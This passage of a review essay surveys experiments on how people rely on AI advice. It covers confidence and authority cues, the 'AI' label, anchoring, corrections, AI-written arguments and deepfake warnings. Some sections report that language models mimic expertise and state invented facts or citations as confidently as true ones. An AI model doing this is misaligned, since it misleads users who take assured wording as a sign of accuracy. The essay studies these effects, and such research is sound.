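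In the second experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or money at stake, their confidence closely matched their accuracy: they averaged 30 for confidence and got 28% of answers right. With AI, their confidence rose to 76 and their accuracy fell to 10%. Asking for a rating may have encouraged guessing, since fewer people declined to answer in this experiment than in the others, but that applied to both groups.

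Money made people more careful with the AI. In the second experiment they asked for its answer on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in the third on 4.5 instead of 5.3. Their accuracy rose by five to seven percentage points. But few went back to saying "I don't know". In the second experiment the stakes barely changed how often people with AI declined to answer. In the third and fourth, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, they declined about six percentage points more often.

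Under that payment rule, answering makes sense only for people who think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Going by the reported averages, among people with money at stake, those who had AI ended up 31 to 35 cents worse off over the six questions than those who did not. That is a sizeable loss when the basic payment was 30 pence.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast these results with the usual finding that people give advice too little weight. The two are only loosely comparable, because that finding mostly comes from people who had already made their own estimate. Someone with no idea what Monica drives has no estimate to compare with the AI's answer, and should give it nearly full weight unless they have reason to doubt it.

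These participants had little reason to distrust the AI. The paper describes no warning about it, and participants never saw the model's name. They probably drew on their experience of other chatbots, some of which do well on these questions. In July 2026 the researchers gave all six questions to three newer models. By the study's answer key, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three, and none correctly answered the one about Monica's vehicle. The experiments therefore show how people respond to an AI that is unexpectedly bad, but not whether they would follow one they knew was bad.

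### Wrong answers that people could have checked

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which people can check by reasoning, unlike a question about the colour of a cartoon turtle. The best-known problem asks what a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the correct answer is five.

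Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried seven reworded problems of this kind. Most could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, in a window beside the question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation with each answer.

In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, and it did not fall measurably when the chatbot made more mistakes. The table shows how often people were right across all problems, whether or not they consulted the chatbot.

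| Experiment | No AI | AI had the right answer | AI had the wrong answer | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per problem. Without AI, their accuracy was 33%, compared with 47% for people with no time limit. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, the deadline lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. People followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers with the deadline and 75% without it, so the deadline did not clearly make them more likely to follow the chatbot. In the pooled results, its main effect was that more people who rejected a wrong answer then failed to find the right one.

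In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones, 92% compared with 88%. They became more selective instead of more suspicious in general, as a good intervention should make them. However, the researchers introduced the reward and the feedback together, so either could be responsible. The rewarded group also still scored 19 points lower on problems where the chatbot was wrong than they did on a problem without AI.

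### Surrender or sensible deference

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They count it as surrender when someone consults the chatbot, gets a wrong answer and repeats it. Across the three experiments, people repeated 73% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them.

That count includes several kinds of people. Some may have thought about the problem and found the explanation convincing. Others may have already chosen the tempting answer before the chatbot agreed with them, since people working alone in the first experiment were wrong 54% of the time. And some may have reasoned that chatbots usually get short arithmetic problems right, and so not checked. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that someone who surrenders adopts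 the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". The experiments recorded people's answers and confidence, but not whether they recognised whose reasoning they were using.

Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible, and their results help to show when. If the chatbot has the right answer on a share p of the problems, the figures from the first experiment imply that people with access to it will do as well as people without it when

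71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

which gives p of about 0.36. Any chatbot that was right more often than that would have helped people on average, even with all their uncritical copying. This one was right about half the time, and people with access to it scored about five points higher than people without. Few users would expect a mainstream chatbot to get more than six in ten such problems wrong.

In the third experiment, the rewarded group got 64% right on their own, so a chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped them. They averaged 63% with it. Deferring helps less as people's own judgment improves, as expected from the switching rule for two-option choices.

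Some evidence also counts against the charitable reading. These problems are quick to check. For example, if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. People who had a reward and feedback caught twice as many errors, so many of the others could probably have caught them but didn't check. But the others had nothing to gain or lose from their answers, so not checking may also have been a sensible use of effort.

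The fact that people kept following the chatbot after feedback does not settle the matter either. The rewarded group still accepted more than half of its wrong answers, but someone who consulted it on half of the problems would have seen only about three of its answers, far too few to estimate its accuracy. The rise in confidence is also less damning because people without the chatbot were overconfident too. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 77% confident and about 51% right, a gap of 26 points, while people without it had a gap of almost 20.

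On balance, the experiments support the claim that people check a chatbot's answers less than they could and feel surer afterwards than they should, which is a more modest claim than surrender. Shaw and Nave's results don't show whether people would keep deferring to a chatbot they knew was wrong half the time, because the researchers hid its error rate and their paper describes no warning.

### Separating ease from the answer itself

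Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues varied how easy the AI's answers were to read, so clumsily worded answers might have had the same effect. Marcoccia and colleagues list fluency as one of three possible explanations, along with trust in the AI and the possibility that having an answer available makes people less reluctant to commit to one.

The size of the effects suggests that ease of reading plays a minor part. In the film experiments, AI access raised confidence by about 1.7 standard deviations when nothing was at stake, roughly thirteen times the effect of clear print on judgments of truth. Smooth, well-organised prose may have a larger effect than clear print, but it would have to be far larger to explain the difference. A more likely cause is that the AI gave people an answer where they had none before.

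Researchers could measure the effects of having a ready answer and of easy wording by giving people the same wrong answer in different forms. One group would see only the answer, "Fiat 500". A second would see a smooth paragraph supporting it, and a third would see a paragraph with the same facts, length and degree of certainty, but with awkward sentences and rarer words. A fourth group would have no AI. Comparing the first group with the fourth would show the effect of having an answer at all. Comparing the second with the third would show the effect of easy wording, provided that reading times confirmed that the awkward paragraph was harder to read. The researchers would also need to test right answers in the same forms, to see whether smooth wording made people less able to tell right answers from wrong ones or more willing to accept either.

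Telling half of each group beforehand how often the AI was wrong would also test whether easy wording outweighs a warning. The researchers would need about 930 people for each paragraph to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of easy wording, assuming it matters no more than easy-to-read print and each person contributes one score.

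## Signs of authority and confidence

When people can't judge an answer on its merits, they often go by who gives it and how sure that person sounds. An authority cue is a sign of expertise or status, such as a title, technical language or an expert manner. A chatbot can use technical language and an expert manner in any answer, right or wrong, so these cues help users only if they appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

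### Knowledge, status and the power to command

Signs of authority can indicate knowledge, status or the power to command. A doctor's opinion of a rash carries weight because she probably knows more about rashes than her patient. A film star's opinion may carry weight because people admire him, even if he knows nothing about skin. A police officer can send drivers down a road they think is wrong because ignoring him would get them into trouble. Of the three, only knowledge makes advice more likely to be right, although status can be indirect evidence of knowledge if someone earned it by being right.

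Obedience experiments mostly test whether people follow orders, which is different from trusting advice on a question with a right answer. In Stanley Milgram's best-known study, from the early 1960s, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the highest level, though many objected as they complied. When the experimenter gave the orders by telephone, fewer than a quarter obeyed to the end, although he knew just as much about the shocks. His expertise may still have mattered, since he assured people that the shocks would do no lasting damage, but the drop suggests that much of the obedience came from his physical presence, which a chatbot doesn't have.

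### Nonsense from a scientist and a guru

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, tested how a source's authority affects credibility when people can't understand the claim. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two obscure, meaningless statements. One appeared with a scientist's name and photograph against a chalkboard, and the other with a spiritual guru's name and photograph against a background of stars. They randomly assigned the statements to the two men. Participants rated the credibility of each statement from 1 to 7.

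Participants rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points higher than the guru's on average, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.79. The difference is 0.41 of a standard deviation, about three times the effect of clear print on judgments of truth. The scientist was rated higher in every country. The gap was smaller among religious people, but someone one standard deviation more religious than average would still have rated the scientist about half a point higher. The researchers had expected very religious people to prefer the guru.

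Neither the scientist nor the guru could give anyone orders, and nobody could have understood the statements, so people probably credited the scientist with more knowledge. However, the names, faces and backgrounds all changed together, and any of them may have contributed. The experiment also didn't test the statements without a source, so part of the gap may come from people rating the guru's statements lower than they would have rated unattributed ones. This is more plausible because ratings of the guru seemed to drive most of the variation between countries.

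The results are weaker evidence of gullibility. About 76% of people rated the scientist's statement at or above the middle of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's, but many may have chosen the middle to show that they couldn't tell. Hoogeveen and colleagues also point out that it is often sensible to defer to experts on claims one can't follow, as most people who accept E = mc² do. Nobody warned the participants that either man was unreliable.

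### Confident people

An advisor can sound confident without having credentials, and people may assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004) call this assumption the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In three experiments, they asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate estimates that matched the outcomes fairly well, while the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor and thought he knew more. In the last experiment, his confidence also affected how many correct judgments they thought he had made.

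Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge often works, because people tend to be surer when they know more. It fails when an advisor is surer than his knowledge justifies. Suppose two advisors pick the same stocks, of which 70% rise, and one says he is 70% sure of each pick while the other says 95%. They are equally knowledgeable about the stocks, but anyone who bets according to the 95% figure will bet too much.

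Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain.

Confidence can also backfire. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurt witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which people judged two witnesses to a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. After that, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

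This correction depends on people seeing the error. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had 377 people, mostly students, guess the weights of strangers from five photographs, before and after seeing an advisor's estimate. Participants had a chance of winning a prize for accuracy. The advisor was either very sure or rather unsure, and either right every time or wrong every time. After each photograph, some participants learned how far off the advisor had been, some learned nothing, and some could give up a lottery ticket to find out. The table gives the average weight of advice.

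| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Sure advisor | Unsure advisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Without feedback, people followed the wrong advisor about as closely as the right one (0.79 and 0.77). With free feedback, they followed the right advisor more closely (0.82) than the wrong one (0.53), and the remaining difference between sure and unsure advisors could easily have been due to chance. The absolute figures may be too high, because the researchers' formula counted moves away from the advice as moves towards it.

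People with free feedback rated the advisor who was sure and wrong least credible, at 2.39, compared with 2.98 for the one who was unsure and wrong. This matches the reversal that Tenney and colleagues found. But sounding sure did not measurably change how closely people followed a wrong advisor.

Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When people could buy feedback, 53% of those with an unsure advisor did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Declining was often reasonable, because feedback cost one ticket, half the most anyone could earn on a photograph, and came too late to help with that photograph. Still, an overconfident advisor benefits if his manner discourages people from looking for his errors.

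### Assured wording from chatbots

A person who bluffs risks their reputation if caught, but a language model can learn to sound like an expert from text alone. Ibrahim and colleagues call this "expert mimicry" and include citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing in it. Models may also state invented facts as confidently as true ones. Citations should make claims easier to check, but they can increase trust even when they give a claim little support, according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

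Asking a model how sure it is has not been a dependable solution. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how well assured wording predicted accuracy. They gave three models from 2024 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and prompted them to say how certain they were. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's most assured answers were wrong, compared with about 19% of its answers to such questions overall, so its assured wording was a useful sign of accuracy. For the larger of two Llama models, the figures were 36% and 33%, so users had no reason to trust its most assured answers more than the rest. Newer models may do better, but users can't easily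 tell whether a particular model's assured answers are more accurate.

Rathi and colleagues then tested how people respond to such wording, with 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs. Each person read hard geography questions, half of them in English, and saw only the opening of an AI's reply to each, such as "I think it's…". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. When the opening sounded very confident, they relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

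Hedged wording made people rely less on answers, but the effect was smaller in Japanese than in English for the same people. Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" so routinely that they may convey little doubt. So although the models hedged more often in Japanese, this may not make their users more careful. Rathi and colleagues estimate that 11.7% of GPT-4o's confident answers in Japanese would be both wrong and followed, compared with 7.5% in English. These figures do not show that Japanese speakers follow more wrong answers overall, because the model used confident wording less often in Japanese.

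Participants could judge only the wording, since the answer itself was missing. In the quiz experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, people judged how likely complete answers were to be correct. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they would have rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users normally don't see, distinguished right from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' accuracy that their prose did not convey.

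In a further experiment, the researchers had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' internal probabilities. People's estimates of accuracy rose with each step up in stated confidence. Looking only at answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, the researchers found that people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

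However, their own answers became no more accurate. Most knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps mainly if people can look for a better one or leave the question unanswered.

An AI's certainty can also affect how sure people feel about their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 208 participants rated their confidence about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Their confidence differed by only about 0.14 points depending on whether the AI was right.

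Signs of doubt do not always make people more cautious. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more often when the display showed its uncertainty about individual words or parts of words, perhaps because such precise doubts made the system look careful and so acted as a sign of authority. Showing uncertainty about the answer as a whole instead lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

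### "AI" as a label

The word "AI" can change how people treat advice even when the advice stays the same. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore report six experiments in which people generally followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The tasks included making estimates from a picture and predicting which songs would be popular. When people guessed a person's weight, they moved 45% of the way towards an estimate they were told came from a computer and 30% of the way towards one they were told came from a person, according to Mimikama's *People's opinions are given less attention than machine advice*. Since people usually rely too little on advice, the label may have improved their answers.

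*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it against the available evidence and their own assessment, which often harmed them and others. Money depended on their choices, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the results.

By contrast, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often chose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm perform. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake, even when they had seen the algorithm do better overall.

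*Who's Sense is This?* (2026) attributes the conflict between Dietvorst and colleagues' findings and those of Logg and colleagues to stakes, because Dietvorst and colleagues used serious subjects such as university admissions, while a wrong guess about a pop song hardly matters. Stakes may contribute, but the experiments differed in other ways. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In several of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own forecast. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who were less accurate because they ignored good advice.

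The kind of task matters across a much larger body of evidence. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 of a standard deviation when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 of a standard deviation. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection, for example, but resist it for therapy and job interviews.

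People prefer AI for tasks where they think it is better, which suggests that the "AI" label mainly signals knowledge, and only about certain tasks. If the label worked through status, people impressed by an AI's fraud detection should also be more willing to accept it as a therapist.

Consumers' aversion to AI also seems to be fading. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results and found an average aversion of 0.21 of a standard deviation, which shrank to almost nothing in the most recent years. They found the most negative responses to robots, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The two teams analysed different collections of studies, so such averages are a poor guide to any particular product.

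Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on chatbot advisors in early conversations and relied on them less only after seeing evidence of inaccuracy. This fits both sets of findings, since the label can raise reliance at first and visible mistakes can then lower it. A chatbot would keep its initial advantage if people didn't see its mistakes.

### An expert manner beside a warning

A disclaimer can make people more careful in general, but it doesn't identify which answers to doubt. People may use an answer's wording to decide whether to check it, but whether that is wise depends on the model. If readers are warned that GPT-4o is wrong about one time in five on the English questions Rathi and colleagues used, a highly assured answer should raise their confidence from about 80% to 89%. For the larger Llama model, they should start at about 67% and stay roughly there, however sure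 the model sounds. Readers of either model who were given only its average error rate would have to guess how much to rely on assured wording.

There is little evidence on how people respond when advice they have been warned about comes with signs of confidence or authority. According to Sah and colleagues, Price and Stone found that people expected more from confident advisors even when information about past accuracy gave them reason not to. That information worked somewhat like a warning, but it concerned fictional human advisors. For AI, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, who found that cues warning against or endorsing an AI's forecasts helped people adjust them for unusual cases. An endorsement is a kind of authority cue, but forecasts don't come with supporting arguments as a chatbot's advice does. Steyvers and colleagues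 and Rathi and colleagues varied how confident a model sounded but not whether people were warned about it, so their experiments cannot show how much of a warning's effect a confident tone would undo.

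## Why people discount a source too little

People can understand and accept a warning and still give the advice too much weight. Wilson and Brekke argued in 1994 that people can correct for an unwanted influence only if they know it exists, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and can control their answers well enough to compensate. People can learn from a warning that an influence exists and perhaps its direction, but seldom its size.

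### Numbers known to be arbitrary

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just considered. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

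In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) asked 408 psychology students how many doctors the local phone book listed. Most first copied down a large "ID number" and compared it with the number of doctors. Some had read an explicit warning that having a large number in mind raises people's later estimates, which asked them not to let this happen to them.

Students who saw no ID number estimated 219 doctors on average. Those who read the correct warning before making the comparison averaged between 487 and 539, depending on the warning's wording and timing. Another group first gave estimates averaging 745, then read the warning and lowered their estimates, but not by enough.

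The early warnings appeared to remove 40% to 50% of the effect, but this estimate is uncertain because such guesses vary enormously and the groups with an ID number did not differ reliably from one another in pairwise tests. Anchoring therefore persisted despite the warnings, though the warnings may still have reduced it. Students also misjudged their own susceptibility, since those who said the number had not affected them still averaged 365.

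Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* recommends discarding the current version of that theory. Chapman and Johnson proposed that people look mainly for reasons the number might be right. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* argues that more than one process is involved, and that people adjust deliberately only from starting points they come up with themselves. If so, a warning should help less when the number comes from a chatbot than when people come up with it themselves.

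These experiments are hard to apply to advice, mainly because a chatbot's estimate is usually more informative than a number on a wheel, so moving towards it is often sensible. Wilson and colleagues found that an arbitrary number did not sway people who knew the subject well, so anchoring should most affect people who ask for advice because they don't know the answer.

### Believing before doubting

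The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people cannot understand a claim without briefly accepting it. Rejecting it is a further step that requires attention, so someone who is distracted before taking that step continues to believe the claim. On this account, people who are warned about a source beforehand still believe its claim at first, and the warning only gives them a reason to reject it afterwards, if they have the time and attention.

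In a 1993 study, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone gave students reports of two robberies and told them that any statement in red was false. The red statements made a crime sound worse for some students and milder for others. Students who only had to read the reports recommended prison terms of about seven years when the red statements made the crime sound worse and six years when they made it sound milder. Students who also had to watch for a particular digit while reading recommended about 11 years and six years, respectively.

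Distracted students may have forgotten which statements were false without ever believing them. An earlier experiment by Gilbert, Krull and Malone has a related weakness. It used invented facts such as "A monishna is a star", and a reader who learns that this is false has almost nothing to remember. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used statements that were informative even when false, and distraction no longer made people more likely to mistake false statements for true ones. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that even distracted people quickly rejected claims that contradicted what they knew, such as "Soft soap is edible".

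These results count against the idea that people always believe a claim before they can reject it. People seem able to reject a false claim at once if they know something about the subject, so Gilbert's account is most plausible when people are busy and the claim is unfamiliar, as is often the case when they ask a chatbot a question.

Sperber, Mercier and colleagues made a broader objection in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and listening would stop being worthwhile. They argued that people therefore evolved ways to check whether a speaker is competent and honest, and whether a claim fits with what they already know. In a 2017 review, Mercier concluded that propaganda and advertising usually persuade fewer people than their reputation suggests.

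People often give advice too little weight, which supports this view. But people can be vigilant in general and still make mistakes with a particular kind of source. Checks that work on people, such as asking whether a speaker would gain by lying, are little help with a language model that invents a citation without any motive to deceive.

### What remains after a retraction

People may keep using a claim to explain events even after they accept that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes a typical experiment, in which people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and later read that the liquids were not the cause. When asked what could have caused the explosions, people often still mention the liquids. They mention them less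 often than people who saw no correction, but often more than people who never read about the liquids.

People keep relying on retracted information even when they demonstrably remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, so forgetting cannot be the full explanation. A common explanation is that the retraction leaves the event without a cause, and people prefer a discredited cause to none. Consistent with this, *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) found in three studies that providing an alternative explanation consistently reduced the effect. On this evidence, a chatbot user who learns that an answer was wrong would benefit from also learning the right one.

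In 2010, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang tested whether warnings reduce people's reliance on retracted information. Some participants read a specific warning that explained the continued influence effect in detail, while others read only a general warning that the media do not always check facts before publishing them. The specific warning reduced reliance more than the general one but did not eliminate it. Adding an alternative explanation to the specific warning reduced reliance further, but some still remained.

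Discrediting a source can also reduce its influence. In *Don't believe them!*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) found that people relied less on misinformation after learning that its source, whether a person or a media outlet, had a conflict of interest or a poor record.

Some continued influence may be reasonable, because people sometimes doubt the retraction. O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) found that many participants did not believe it. Someone who reads that the police reported finding flammable liquids and later denied it might suspect a cover-up. These experiments therefore probably overstate how often people rely on information they firmly believe is false.

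### When a message outlasts its warning

A warning about a source can lose its effect over time. In the sleeper effect, a message from a discredited source becomes more persuasive as people stop connecting the message with its source. Hovland and colleagues coined the term after finding that an army propaganda film had changed American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

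The sleeper effect proved hard to reproduce. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 sets of results, most of them from university students, with an average gap of 18 days between the message and the later test. People who had reason to distrust the message became 0.08 of a standard deviation more persuaded over time, but people who had seen no message shifted by the same amount, so on average there was no real delayed gain.

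Agreement clearly rose, by 0.25 of a standard deviation, only when people learned of the problem with the source after reading the message and were able and motivated to think about its arguments. The researchers judged ability and motivation by whether people read the message more than once, already knew about the topic, or had a personal stake in it. The gain was larger when the warning had initially cancelled more of the message's effect. Agreement did not reliably increase when people learned of the problem before reading the message.

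Timing may matter because people who hear the warning last have already absorbed the arguments, and they forget the warning sooner than the arguments. *The continued influence effect and situation models* makes a similar proposal about corrections. It proposes that people who learn early that a source is poor take this into account as they work out what happened, whereas those who learn it later store it separately and may soon stop connecting it with the story.

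By this reasoning, the permanent notice beside a chatbot should not produce much of a sleeper effect, because regular users know about it before they read an answer. The effect is more likely when someone carefully reads a chatbot's argument about a subject they care about and learns only afterwards that the chatbot is unreliable.

However, the effect of even an early warning may fade. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) found that warning labels on false political headlines worked well at first. Two weeks later, people readily believed the same headlines when they saw them without labels, even if the label had first been shown before the headline. Repetition may have contributed, since the headlines were familiar by then.

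Researchers don't yet know whether the sleeper effect occurs with chatbot advice. Kumkale and Albarracín's studies predate chatbots, and in the main experiments on AI-written messages and fake videos described below, people answered questions in the same session. To test for the effect, researchers could have people read a chatbot's argument and tell them, either before or after they read it, that the chatbot was wrong half the time. They could then ask people's opinions immediately and again three weeks later, and compare any change with the change among people who never read the argument.

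### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Some people remember the warning, believe it and know what it implies for their decision, but still follow the advice. Jane Risen called this acquiescence in *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (2016), a paper about superstition and other powerful intuitions. Risen treated noticing an error and correcting it as separate steps, so a person can recognize that an intuition is wrong and still follow it. Many theories of reasoning assume instead that people correct such errors once they notice them.

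Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) offered people a dollar for drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. People often chose a bowl with, for example, 7 red beans among 100 over a bowl with 1 red bean among 10. Some said they knew the odds were worse, but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

Failing to notice an error is different from noticing it and following the intuition anyway. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone who answers "ten cents" has usually not checked the sum, and will change the answer when shown why it is wrong. A person who prefers the larger bowl may already know that it offers a 7% chance of winning and the smaller one 10%, so explaining the odds again would not help. Similarly, a clearer warning would not help a chatbot user who thinks "I know it's often wrong, but this feels right". A rule made in advance, such as always looking up drug doses elsewhere,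 may work better because it leaves the user less room to treat this case as an exception.

Choosing the larger bowl costs only three cents on average, so some people may have followed a feeling because they had little to lose. They may also have worked out the odds only when the researchers asked them to explain their choice. Walco and Risen (2017) addressed the second possibility by asking people which option was more rational, and some who answered correctly still chose the other option. It is less clear how often people do this when a mistake would be expensive.

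The closest evidence from chatbot users comes from the doubters in the Chinese fortune-telling interviews, but the interviewers did not test whether any of them had acted against their own judgment. Acquiescence differs from compliance because people can comply with advice that doesn't feel right to them.

### Messages labelled as AI-written

Labels that identify a message as AI-written state its origin, though they are often discussed as warnings. They give readers a reason to discount the message only if those readers think AI is less reliable than whoever would otherwise have written it.

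In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had GPT-4o write arguments for four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They gave 1,601 Americans one argument each and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. On average, the arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could therefore have removed at most about a fifth of the arguments' effect.

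Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message. But this does not mean they ignored a reason for doubt, because the label called the AI an expert and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the arguments. Readers who judged the arguments on their merits had little reason to change their minds because of who wrote them.

Other studies have found that people rate text lower when it is labeled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author instead of a human. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it, so this finding does not directly contradict Gallegos and colleagues' results.

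Telling people where advice comes from may not change their behaviour either. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) gave people advice that encouraged them to lie for money. The advice made them less honest, and telling them that an AI had written it made no measurable difference.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested an actual warning of unreliability in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Most of the 603 Americans in their first experiment read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, arguing that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a 174-word explanation that AI systems can repeat human biases and produce false claims. The warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not reliably reduce the article's influence on their views about the economy.

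In the second experiment, correcting the article's claims reduced its influence, but only the warning and correction together eliminated it. One possible reason is that someone who distrusts AI in general still has to decide which sentences in a plausible article to reject. However, agreeing with a contested economic theory is not clearly a mistake, unlike believing an invented fact.

### Videos flagged as fake

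A deepfake is a video made or altered with AI that appears to show someone doing or saying something they didn't. Viewers who know a video confession is fake should disregard it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether they do.

In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched a fictional local official apparently admit to taking a bribe. Some saw a deepfake and others a real recording of an actor. Before the video, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and some read that this video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A comparison group saw a version with noise covering the confession. Viewers then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say.

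| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| None, confession inaudible | – | −0.29 |

The specific warning removed just over 60% of the deepfake's effect. The general warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much, although it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered ratings for the real recording, so it seems to have made viewers more skeptical of video evidence in general.

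More surprisingly, even viewers who said the video was fake gave higher guilt ratings in the first experiment than people who could not hear the confession. Their average rating was 0.87, compared with −0.40, and they made up 52 of the 75 people who saw the flagged deepfake. However, this group included people who answered "maybe" as well as "probably" and "definitely", so some of them may have doubted the warning.

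Such doubts would justify some influence. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the official took a bribe, and that a genuine confession would raise this to 95%. If you are 85% sure the video is fake, and think a fake tells you nothing about his guilt, your estimate should be

0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.31

The video should then raise your estimate from 20% to 31%, even though you mostly believe the warning. Only someone certain that the video was fake should stay at 20%.

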